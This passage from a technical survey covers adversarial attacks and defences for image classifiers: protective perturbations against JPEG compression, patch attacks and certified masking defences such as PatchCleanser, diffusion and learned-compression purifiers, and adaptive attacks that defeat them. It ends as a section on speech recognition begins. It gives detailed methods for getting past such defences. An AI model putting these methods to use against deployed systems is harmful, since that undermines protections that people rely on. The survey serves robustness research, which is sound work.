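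PGD with an L∞ budget adds high frequencies of its own because it uses only the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square one with sharp edges. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that this leaks low-frequency information into high frequencies, so an L∞ attack restricted to low frequencies does not stay entirely within them. L2 attacks do not have this problem.

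Guo and colleagues tested the classifier's sensitivity more directly by adding unoptimised random noise. Low-frequency noise changed its prediction more often than noise of the same size spread over all frequencies. The classifier had evidently always been vulnerable to low-frequency changes, but early attackers had no reason to concentrate on them.

### Protecting photographs from misuse

People can also use adversarial perturbations to protect their own pictures. DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning an image generator on a particular person, needs only four to eight photographs, so anyone can use it to make deepfakes from a public profile. A protective perturbation is meant to disrupt this fine-tuning, but social-media platforms compress uploads, which can remove the protection before anyone downloads the picture.

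*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) optimised a protective perturbation with a budget of 8/255, including JPEG in most training steps. During the first half of training, it gradually widened the range of JPEG qualities from 95 alone to 50 to 95, because heavy compression at the start made the gradients unstable.

They describe their method as the first to make perturbations robust to JPEG by passing gradients through a differentiable version of it, but Shin and Song had done this in 2017. The later method is also cruder, because it uses BPDA with the identity in place of rounding. Unlike Shin and Song's, its gradient does not give more weight to the coefficients that survive. Any shift of the perturbation towards those coefficients has to come from computing the loss on the compressed picture.

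The perturbation does seem to have shifted to frequencies that survive compression. Fardin and colleagues found its energy concentrated in low and middle frequencies, and their survival score rose from about 35% to 91.3%. The score is the square root of the product of two measures, how well the perturbation keeps its direction and how well it keeps its size, so the product is about 83%.

They estimated protection by measuring an image generator's loss when it reconstructed the protected pictures after compression. A higher loss means better protection. The loss was higher than with PhotoGuard, an earlier protection method, at all nine qualities tested, by about 0.12 on average. The gain was largest at quality 100, the lightest compression, where it was 0.21, and was only 0.02 at quality 60, which contradicts their statement that the method helps most under heavy compression.

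The evidence is preliminary. The test used four faces, and the spread of the measurements was often as large as the gain. At five of the nine JPEG quality levels, pictures protected by PhotoGuard had a lower loss than unprotected ones, which suggests that the measure is noisy. Fardin and colleagues did not train DreamBooth on the protected pictures, so they have not shown that the perturbation prevents deepfakes. They also did not test their method without the JPEG layer, so the gain over PhotoGuard may come from other parts of the training.

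Protection can also be harder than attack, because an attacker can adapt a perturbation to a known filter, while someone protecting a photograph has to publish it before knowing which filters others will apply. Anyone who downloads the photograph can compress it below quality 50 or try other filters until the protection fails.

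## Patches on images: from smoothing filters to certified masking

JPEG and most of the other image filters described so far target faint changes spread over a whole picture. In a patch attack, the attacker can set every pixel in one small area to any value but can't change the rest of the picture, so the perturbation budget limits the patch's size and not its strength. An attacker can also print a patch and stick it on a real object.

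*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) showed that patches covering 2% of the pixels and none of the main object could fool an ImageNet classifier. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) reported that a patch of this size cut accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. When the attacker ignored the filter, JPEG compression at quality 80 raised accuracy to only 18.1%, but a median filter raised it to 63.9%. However, the median filter smooths the whole image, and it lowered accuracy on clean images to 70.6%. Because a strong patch is conspicuous, designers also built filters that find the patch and erase it.

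### Filters that find the patch

Local Gradients Smoothing relies on patches being full of sharp edges. At each pixel, the filter measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically and combines the two into an edge strength g. It rescales g so that the weakest edge in the picture is 0 and the strongest is 1. To spare ordinary detail, it divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block where the average is 0.1 or less. It then darkens the remaining edges:

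T(x) = x · (1 − λ·g(x)),

where λ is 2.3 and the product λ·g cannot exceed 1. A pixel with a brightness of 200 and g = 0.2 drops to 108, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black.

With this filter, accuracy was 70.9% against a 42 × 42 patch on a 299 × 299 picture, almost the same as on clean pictures (71.1%). Against a 60 × 60 patch, the filter raised accuracy from 0.8% to 69.4%.

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch like a watermark to be removed. His filter computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer. These pixels are usually scattered in an ordinary picture, but a patch produces one dense cluster. The filter closes small gaps between marked pixels, ignores clusters below a certain area and blacks out the larger ones. On the VGG-19 classifier, it restored the right answer for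 98% of pictures when the attacker used a 2% patch to force a chosen wrong class.

The filter removes the patch if there is one, but it also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, where the dense cluster it finds is often the object itself. Hayes reported that clean accuracy fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. When Naseer and colleagues ran his filter on a different classifier, accuracy was 52.8% on clean pictures and 67.7% on attacked ones.

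### Attacks that include the filter

Both papers included adaptive tests. Naseer and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function in place of the filter on the backward pass, and their attack succeeded on 18% of pictures, against 88% without a filter. Hayes found that a straightforward attack on the filtered classifier stalled because, as soon as the patch's cluster exceeded the area threshold, the filter hid the patch and the attacker learned nothing more.

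*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that defeated both filters with patches restricted to the corners of the image. The researchers used BPDA with the identity function against digital watermarking. For Local Gradients Smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing formula itself. Its block threshold has no useful gradient, but the rest of the formula provided enough for the attack. The table gives accuracy under attack on ImageNet.

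| Filter | Attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Includes the filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Includes the filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

In Naseer and colleagues' tests, the classifier without a filter scored 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% at these three sizes. The attacks differed, but the comparison suggests that smoothing gave almost no protection against an informed attacker.

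The identity stand-in probably explains why Naseer and colleagues' own adaptive test looked so much better. This stand-in works when a filter leaves its input nearly unchanged, but their filter turns much of the patch black. An attacker who follows the identity's gradient may brighten a pixel to strengthen the attack, but the sharper edge makes the filter darken that pixel. Their attack also aimed at a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

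### How the patch's pattern changes

Chiang and colleagues do not show or describe their new patches, but the smoothing formula indicates what could get through. Suppose a 15 × 15 block contains two flat colours, and the boundary between them gives one column of 15 pixels an edge strength of 1. The block's average edge strength is 15/225, or 0.067, so the filter does not change the block. A patch made of flat areas with few boundaries can therefore pass unchanged, while fine noise with the same contrast turns black. The attacker can also use moderate edges, since a pixel with an edge strength of g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness.

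Hayes did describe a new attack pattern against his own filter, in which the attacker scatters the altered pixels so that they form no dense cluster. The attacker changed 2% of the pixels in every test, but the area in which those pixels could lie varied. The filter restored 98.0% of pictures when the pixels filled a compact patch, 91.2% when they were confined to an area covering 5% of the picture, 29.9% when that area was a quarter of the picture, and 4.6% when they could be anywhere. The Mask Filter-Aware Dash Attack on event cameras spreads its false events in a similar way.

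Pixels scattered over a quarter of the picture no longer count as a patch, so Hayes concluded that his filter was sufficient against attackers confined to a small area. Chiang and colleagues' results contradict this conclusion because their patches stayed compact.

### From tests to proofs

Chiang and colleagues responded to these failures with the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in the network could take. For a given patch position, each pixel under the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, and the other pixels are fixed. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, for example, then 0.5a − 0.3b lies between −0.3 and 0.5. If the correct class's lowest possible score still exceeds every other class's highest possible score, no patch at that position can change the answer.

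The program has to repeat this for each of the 784 positions that a 5 × 5 patch can take on a 32 × 32 picture. The calculated ranges are also usually much wider than the real ones, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. On CIFAR-10, the best model had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3% against a 5 × 5 patch. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

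*PatchGuard* (2020) uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The defence masks the suspicious ones. This certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, but clean accuracy was only 54.6% because each feature depended on so little of the image.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) instead covers parts of the image and compares the classifier's predictions. It works with any classifier, but it only detects attacks, so an attacker can still disable the system by triggering a detection every time.

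### PatchCleanser's double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image to recover the correct label rather than to flag an attack. It masks one part of the image, classifies the result, and repeats this with the mask in other places. At least one mask has to cover the whole patch, wherever it is, because a partly hidden patch could still mislead the classifier.

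If an image is a row of six pixels and a patch is two pixels wide, three masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Mask A covers pixels 1–3, B covers 3–5 and C covers 4–6. Masks over pixels 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 would be too narrow, because none of them would fully cover a patch on pixels 2–3. In general, if neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

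PatchCleanser then works in up to three steps:

1. Classify the picture under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask answers match the original one, return it. If not, discard it.
3. If no minority answer survives, return the majority answer.

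Suppose the six-pixel picture shows a dog and the patch is on pixels 3–4. Only mask B hides the whole patch, so the attacker may control the classifier's answers under A and C but not under B. Suppose also that the classifier recognises the dog in the clean picture under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

The attacker cannot get a unanimous "cat", because B hides the patch and the answer under B is "dog". If A and C both give "cat", "dog" is the minority answer. The patch stays hidden when any second mask is added to B, so every two-mask answer is "dog" and the filter returns "dog". If A gives "dog" and C gives "cat", "cat" is the minority answer. Adding B to C hides the patch and gives "dog", so the filter discards "cat" and returns "dog".

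The same argument works for any number of masks. A wrong minority answer never survives the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch. If the right answer is in the minority, it survives under the first-round mask that hides the patch.

Agreement among the masked answers therefore guarantees the result only if the clean picture passes the two-mask test. If the classifier mistook the clean dog for a cat under mask B, an attacker might get it to answer "cat" under all three masks. Xiang and colleagues run the test on clean pictures with known labels, and the share that passes is the certified accuracy. Knowing the masks doesn't help an attacker, because the proof covers every position and content of the patch.

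### Certified accuracy and its limits

The main test assumed one square patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 32 × 32 pixels, placed anywhere. PatchCleanser used 36 masks, each 64 × 64 pixels by its sizing rule. With a vision transformer as the classifier, it certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the filter. It classified another 21.8% correctly without an attack but could not certify them, so a patch that fools it may or may not exist for those pictures.

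Larger patches, other shapes and second patches all lower the certified accuracy:

| Patch allowed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 64 × 64 pixels (8%) | 46.1% |
| One square, 112 × 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 500 pictures, on which the figure for a single 1% square was 68.2%. In every row, the defender has chosen masks for that kind of patch in advance. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, or if there are two where the defender planned for one. It also doesn't cover faint changes over the whole picture, for which researchers have developed other certificates, such as randomised smoothing.

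Masking is also slow. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture, and certifying one picture requires 666 classifications, one for each mask and each pair of masks. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds per picture but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

### Certified patch defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to raise certified accuracy, reduce computation and extend the guarantee. The highest reported certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet is 75.5%, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The method uses a single round of masks, placed so that six of them hide any possible patch. When the predictions on the masked images disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly six times, if there is one, and otherwise the majority class.

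Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule is safe. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch correctly give "dog". If an attacker could make the other masks give one more "dog", exactly six "cats" and "fox" for the rest, the attack would succeed, because only "cat" would appear exactly six times. A real patch may not be able to control the answers this precisely, but a certificate has to rule out that possibility. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9% for the best earlier certified defence that uses a vision transformer.

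The single round does not obviously take less computation either. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while the number of mask pairs grows with the square of that number. But by the formula in *CertMask*, hiding a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks requires 1,176 masks, more than the 666 classifications in PatchCleanser's full test.

After deployment, pictures arrive without labels and may already contain a patch. A defender could still run the two-mask test, using the classifier's own answer in place of the label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean picture passes this test, no successfully attacked version of it can. The classifier gives one answer for the attacked picture and another once a mask hides the patch, so the answers never all agree.

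MRCert solves this by applying up to four masks at once, and it assumes that an incoming picture contains at most one patch. In a test with 16 × 16 patches on ImageNet, it certified 35.1% of the successfully attacked pictures. *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. The extra masks make clean pictures harder to certify. Against 32 × 32 patches, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean pictures and PatchCURE 53.4%. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

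*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certificates to classifiers that give a picture several labels, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the true label stays among a model's top few answers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee for detectors to pictures that the classifier gets wrong or labels inconsistently under different masks.

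All these masking methods need a classifier that can classify pictures with parts missing. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign pictures with one network and 4.8% with another, against a 2.4% patch. Against real patches, it scored slightly below the undefended classifiers, because the networks misclassified the masked signs. Training the networks on masked pictures raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

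These experiments used only digital patches. The certificate would also cover a printed sticker, as long as everything the sticker changes in the picture, including any shadow or reflection, stays within the assumed square.

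## Generative purifiers: diffusion models and learned compression

A generative purifier redraws the whole picture using a neural network that has learned what natural photographs look like, whereas a masking defence erases part of the picture and leaves the classifier to work with the rest. Designers hope the new picture will keep the subject and lose the perturbation. Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues only partly defeated in 2018, worked this way. Since 2022 designers have turned to diffusion models, which generate much better pictures.

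### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model generates images with a denoiser, a network trained to estimate random noise of many strengths added to photographs. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which runs only the end of this process:

1. Add noise to the attacked image x_a, up to a chosen step t*: x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1−α) · ε. Here ε is random Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
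2. Run the denoiser from step t* back to step 0.
3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

With a common noise schedule, α is about 0.90 after 100 of 1,000 steps. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 41 on the 0–255 brightness scale. A perturbation of 8/255 is about a fifth of that. According to *LightPure* (2024), adding noise for 7.5% to 15% of the full schedule is enough, depending on the dataset.

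Nie and colleagues proved two theorems about the choice of t*. The first says that noise steadily brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. The second bounds the distance between the clean image and the purified one:

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + (two terms that grow with t*).

The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the subject. Neither theorem guarantees robustness. The first compares whole distributions and gives no rate. The bound in the second is smallest when there is no purification, so it describes only the damage that noise does.

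Lee and Kim (2023) tested the trade-off more directly in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* by varying t* from 30 to 300 steps on CIFAR-10. As t* increased, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. With one kind of denoiser, robust accuracy was 44.8% at 100 steps and 50.4% at 200.

### The first adaptive tests

Purification runs a large network many times, and PGD needs the gradient through all of those runs. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Under this attack, DiffPure kept about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Nie and colleagues reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points on ImageNet.

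The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on a numerical solver whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead used the fact that a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They attacked a version with few enough steps to differentiate directly, then tested the perturbations on the full defence. Its accuracy under attack was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients.

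BPDA with the identity function left accuracy at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the identity approximates a diffusion purifier poorly because the purifier, unlike blurring or JPEG, makes large structured changes even to clean images.

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a variant that keeps pulling the purified picture towards the input to preserve its content. This guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to as much as 93.8%, but lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. Robust accuracy probably fell because the input contains the perturbation, so pulling the picture towards the input brings the perturbation back.

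Purification did not combine well with adversarial training either. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.0% by itself and 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem by storing only the intermediate pictures and recomputing the network's internal values one step at a time during backpropagation. It also added a loss that pushes each partly denoised picture away from the corresponding picture in the noising phase, which gives the attack a useful signal early in the chain. Accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88% on one classifier and from 71.29% to 45.31% on a larger one.

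Two separate methods had now put DiffPure at about 47% on the same type of classifier. Both tests shared a weakness in how they counted success, so this may not have been the defence's true level even though the results agreed.

### Correct gradients and repeated attempts

DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so the same attacked image can fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Most tests purified the finished adversarial example only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the image again. If each purification has a 20% chance of ending in a misclassification, ten attempts produce at least one misclassification 89% of the time.

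*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also identifies randomness as the source of the apparent robustness. In its tests, the attacker knew both the model and the random draws, and the purifiers could not remove the perturbations.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found faults in all the earlier code for computing exact gradients. In some cases, rounding made the backward pass call the denoiser at slightly different time steps than the forward pass did. Other code averaged over too few random draws, or ignored the gradient that flows through the guidance in methods such as GDMP.

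They corrected these faults and scored DiffPure in two ways. In the stricter test, an attack succeeded if the classifier got any of ten purified copies wrong. In the other test, the defence classified all ten copies and returned the majority answer. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 in every row except the last.

| Test | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
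|---|---|---|
| Adjoint attack, as Kang and colleagues report it | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, shorter chain | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues, DiffAttack | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Kassis and colleagues, any of ten wrong | not given | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten wrong | not given | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority wrong | 2.73% | 3.13% |

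Much of the fall to 17.19% comes from the new scoring. When Kassis and colleagues purified each image only once, their corrected attack left DiffPure at 48.05%, close to the 2023 results, though the attack used just 10 optimisation steps. The stricter test also checks ten new purifications at every step of the attack, so a perturbation that usually fails can count as a success.

An attack's success also depends on computing the gradients correctly. Under the same rule, where any mistake in ten counts as a failure, the DiffHammer attack reduced accuracy to 22.66% with its original code and 10.16% with corrected gradients. Under majority voting, DiffHammer and DiffAttack did about as well against DiffPure as a standard attack once all three used the corrected gradients, so their special techniques had apparently added little.

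The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was more than 92%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not allow by default. With this enabled, accuracy fell to 2.7–4.3% under the any-mistake rule and 25.8–27.7% under majority voting.

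Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The denoiser is a neural network and can be fooled like any other, whereas designers had assumed that a purifier always returns something close to a natural image, so an attacker could only try to slip past it. The paper proves that the gradient of the full system steers the denoiser towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. The proof identifies what the attack optimises, but it does not establish how far an attacker can push the denoiser within a given budget.

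### A smooth perturbation that denoising leaves in place

With majority voting, DiffPure still kept 39.45% accuracy, because a perturbation has to work in most random draws. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that the noise easily hides sharp changes to individual pixels and that smooth changes would survive it.

Their low-frequency attack passes the picture through a chain of smoothing filters. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with its own set of weights, and the attack optimises all the weights. It also adds a direct change δ before the filters, which spread it over the surrounding pixels. The attack minimises

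(classifier's success on the purified picture) + c · max(LPIPS − 0.05, 0).

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look. The second term is zero while this difference stays below 0.05.

A linear denoiser shows why smooth perturbations survive purification. If a photograph has energy S at some frequency and the noise has energy N, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction S/(S+N) of the input at that frequency. The added noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their energy at low ones. Where S is 100 times N, the denoiser keeps 99% of a perturbation, and where S is a tenth of N, it keeps 9%. A diffusion model is far more complex, but it has also learned that slow variation probably belongs to the picture and faint, fine grain probably doesn't. JPEG also preserves low frequencies, though for a different reason.

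Under majority voting, the attack left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet, across DiffPure, GDMP and several classifiers. It also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 39.45%, because the attack has no L∞ limit. Kassis and colleagues say that smooth changes allow larger perturbations. They took their threshold of 0.05 from earlier work, as a level of change people do not notice. The drop may therefore come partly from the larger changes and partly from the lower frequencies. Running the same attack with an added L∞ cap of 8/255 would separate the two effects.

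AntiPure, a protective perturbation from 2025, seems to contradict this result. Like MetaCloak-JPEG, it is meant to disrupt fine-tuning on someone's photographs, but it is designed to withstand purification rather than compression. It works in high frequencies because the purifier controls them only weakly.

The two findings are compatible if the perturbations act in different ways. A smooth change passes through the denoiser as part of the picture. The noise hides most fine detail, so the denoiser has to generate a replacement. Many textures would look plausible in the same place, so a perturbation optimised against the purifier may influence which one the denoiser generates, even if little of the perturbation survives.

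The perturbations also have different goals. A protective perturbation succeeds if it spoils the texture that the generator learns, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change the apparent class. Under majority voting, the attack has to do this in most draws, which favours changes that survive the purifier in every draw. Testing both perturbations on one purifier, with the same noise level and budget, would show whether this explanation is right.

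### Purifiers that optimise the picture

Some newer purifiers skip the noise-then-denoise sequence. They treat the picture as something to optimise, and adjust it in small steps until the diffusion model rates it as more natural. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, do this with two or three denoised versions of the picture at once. A version made with heavy noise (u_c) has lost most of the perturbation but also detail, and one made with light noise (u_f) keeps more of both. TARO moves the picture towards

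u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c).

If a pixel is 100 in the heavy-noise version and 110 in the light-noise version, the target is 105 with γ = 0.5 and 115 with γ = 1.5. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 87% with γ = 1.5 but 56% with γ = 3, which exaggerates the remaining perturbation along with the detail.

An earlier method by the same researchers, AAOpt, adds a second network that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. TARO-2-AA combines this network with two denoised versions. Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* against four purifiers on CIFAR-10:

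| Purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0% |
| DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure with a newer denoiser | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.41% ± 4.4 |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.10% ± 1.5 |

Each attack was so slow that the test used only 64 images, with results averaged over three trials. Each image counts for 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between AAOpt and TARO-2-AA is three images and could easily be chance. The gap between these two and DiffPure is far too large to be chance.

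Both successful purifiers in this test use the network trained on adversarial perturbations. TARO without that network is weaker against changes that spread smoothly over a picture. Under an L2 attack, TARO-2, which lacks the network, kept 69% accuracy, while TARO-2-AA, which includes it, kept 88%. The low-frequency result is therefore weak evidence of how well optimisation would work alone.

It also depends on whether the attack differentiated the purifier correctly. Each round of the purifier's inner loop changes the picture z by

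z_(t+1) = z_t − η · ∇L(z_t),

where L is lower for more natural pictures. The attacker needs to know how a change in z_t affects z_(t+1). In one dimension the answer is 1 − η·L″(z_t), where L″ is the curvature of L. If the attack code treats the inner gradient as a fixed number, the curvature term vanishes and the answer becomes 1, as if the purifier left every perturbation alone.

Suppose η·L″ is 0.9 for a fine pattern and 0.1 for a smooth one. Five rounds of purification shrink the fine pattern to 0.001% of its original size and the smooth one to 59%. A correct attack would therefore put its budget into the smooth pattern, but an attack with the broken gradient treats both as equally durable and may waste most of its budget on the fine one.

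Wesego and Rooshenas warn that this mistake is easy to make because PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, drops the curvature term unless the programmer requests it. Averaging over random draws does not fix the error. They re-tested two versions of the purifier CLIPure using the full gradient, and robust accuracy fell from the originally reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0% for both.

The designers' main tests use a one-step approximation to the gradient, and TARO-2 kept 88.27% accuracy under that attack. In a smaller test on 128 images, which differentiated the whole inner loop and used a different attack, it kept 71.09%. TARO-2-AA held up much better, at 86.91% and 87.50%. This is encouraging, but every earlier purifier in this dispute looked strong until other researchers attacked it, and so far mainly its own designers have attacked TARO-2-AA.

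### Compression that produces realistic pictures

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) presents the main evidence that some generative purifiers are hard to defeat. The paper reports tests of learned compression, in which one network reduces a picture to a short code and a second network reconstructs the picture from that code. This discards detail, as JPEG does, but the second network can also fill in plausible new detail, such as leaves on a tree, which JPEG cannot do.

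Engineers judge such systems by distortion, which is how far the new picture is from the original, and by realism, which is how closely the redrawn pictures as a group resemble natural photographs. A picture with the wrong leaves can therefore still be realistic. Two of the systems, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting, so the researchers could change realism within a single network. Hyperprior and HiFiC are separate systems with low and high realism, respectively.

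The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255, using the most effective attack on each system.

| Compression system | Clean, low realism | Attacked, low realism | Clean, high realism | Attacked, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 78.73% | 0.02% | 61.53% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 52.80% | 12.20% | 63.06% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 46.02% | 8.60% | 61.72% | 21.18% |

JPEG kept 0.24%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a purifier harder to attack and that gradient masking is not the cause.

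Most of the attacks in this table ran for only 10 PGD steps. In a longer test on 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 6.46% after 400 at high realism, and from 8.56% to 1.52% at low realism. Realism still helped after 400 steps, but far less than after 10, and accuracy was still dropping between 200 and 400 steps.

Higher realism also raised CRDR's clean accuracy by about 16 points, since the classifier is more accurate on natural-looking pictures. This explains only part of the advantage under attack. Of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, the system still got about 10% right after 400 steps at high realism, compared with 3% at low realism.

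Three observations support the claim about gradient masking. First, a 400-step attack at 16/255 reduced CRDR to 1.30%, so its gradients are usable. Hyperprior kept 77.84% in the same test and did about as well when the researchers replaced its gradients with random numbers, which showed that its robustness came from masking. Second, the loss varied about equally around attacked images at low and high realism, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32. Third, at 4/255 and 8/255, attacks that used CRDR's true gradients did better than attacks that used a separate network in its place.

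These observations rule out complete masking but not partial masking. An attack that succeeds with a large budget may still miss adversarial examples within a small one. At both realism settings, the loss around images defended by CRDR was also about six times as variable as for the bare classifier (0.05), which makes the search harder. At 16/255, the attack using the stand-in network left 7.98% accuracy, compared with 13.93% for the attack using the true gradients.

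Another of their tests suggests that realism itself adds some masking. The researchers attacked CRDR at high realism with gradients computed at different realism settings. Gradients from the same high setting left accuracy at 24.32%, while those from a much lower setting reduced it to 21.18%. At low realism, gradients from the same setting worked best. The difference at high realism is small, but it is consistent with realistic detail making the gradients less useful. Räber and colleagues acknowledge that some masking remains in CRDR.

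The question is hard to settle for diffusion models, which usually produce the most realistic pictures, because they require so much computation. Räber and colleagues did not test diffusion-based compression, but they did attack Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier, which took more than an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Attacking it with a stand-in network failed completely. PGD through a weaker version with nine denoising steps reduced accuracy to roughly 20%, but they could run it on only 64 images because each high-end graphics processor handled 16 a day.

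Realism may therefore leave fewer adversarial examples within the budget, or it may only make them harder to find. An experiment on CRDR could separate these explanations by comparing low and high realism at compression levels that give equal clean accuracy. It would add PGD steps and random restarts until accuracy stopped falling. It would also test perturbations found in other ways, including with gradients from other realism settings, the smooth attack from *DiffBreak* under the same L∞ limit, and a search that uses only the system's predictions. An image would count as robust only if every attack failed.

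If the high-realism advantage disappeared, the earlier attacks had been too weak, but if it persisted across all the attacks, realism would be the better explanation. DiffPure redraws natural-looking photographs, yet its accuracy still fell to almost zero, so realism is not enough against smooth changes with a perceptual limit. The results on diffusion purifiers don't show whether realism helps against the smaller changes that an L∞ limit of 4/255 or 8/255 allows.

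## Speech recognition: removing what people cannot hear

The smooth attack on DiffPure used a neural network to estimate whether people would notice a change. For sound, researchers have direct measurements of what people can hear, and formats such as MP3 already use them to discard inaudible detail. Attackers can hide a perturbation in the inaudible part of a recording. Dompteur, a defence from 2021, deletes that part before the speech recogniser processes the recording. Some attacks will still succeed, but Dompteur is designed to make them audible.

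### Auditory masking

Three limits of human hearing matter here:

- In silence, people hear a sound only above a certain level, which is much higher for very low and very high frequencies than for those in between.
- A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies.
- A loud sound also hides quieter sounds of the same frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, more weakly, just before it starts.

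The last two effects are called auditory masking. A psychoacoustic model uses such limits to calculate a hearing threshold H(n,k) for each short time frame n and frequency band k. Suppose a voice has a strong component at 1,000 Hz, which raises the threshold at 1,100 Hz to 40 decibels (dB). A listener will not hear a 35 dB tone at 1,100 Hz while the voice lasts, but might hear it easily in a quiet room.

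Speech recognisers don't have these limits and can use any pattern in a recording that helps them, whether or not people can hear it. The recordings they work on typically contain frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while the human voice lies mostly between 300 and 5,000 Hz.

### Hiding a perturbation under the threshold

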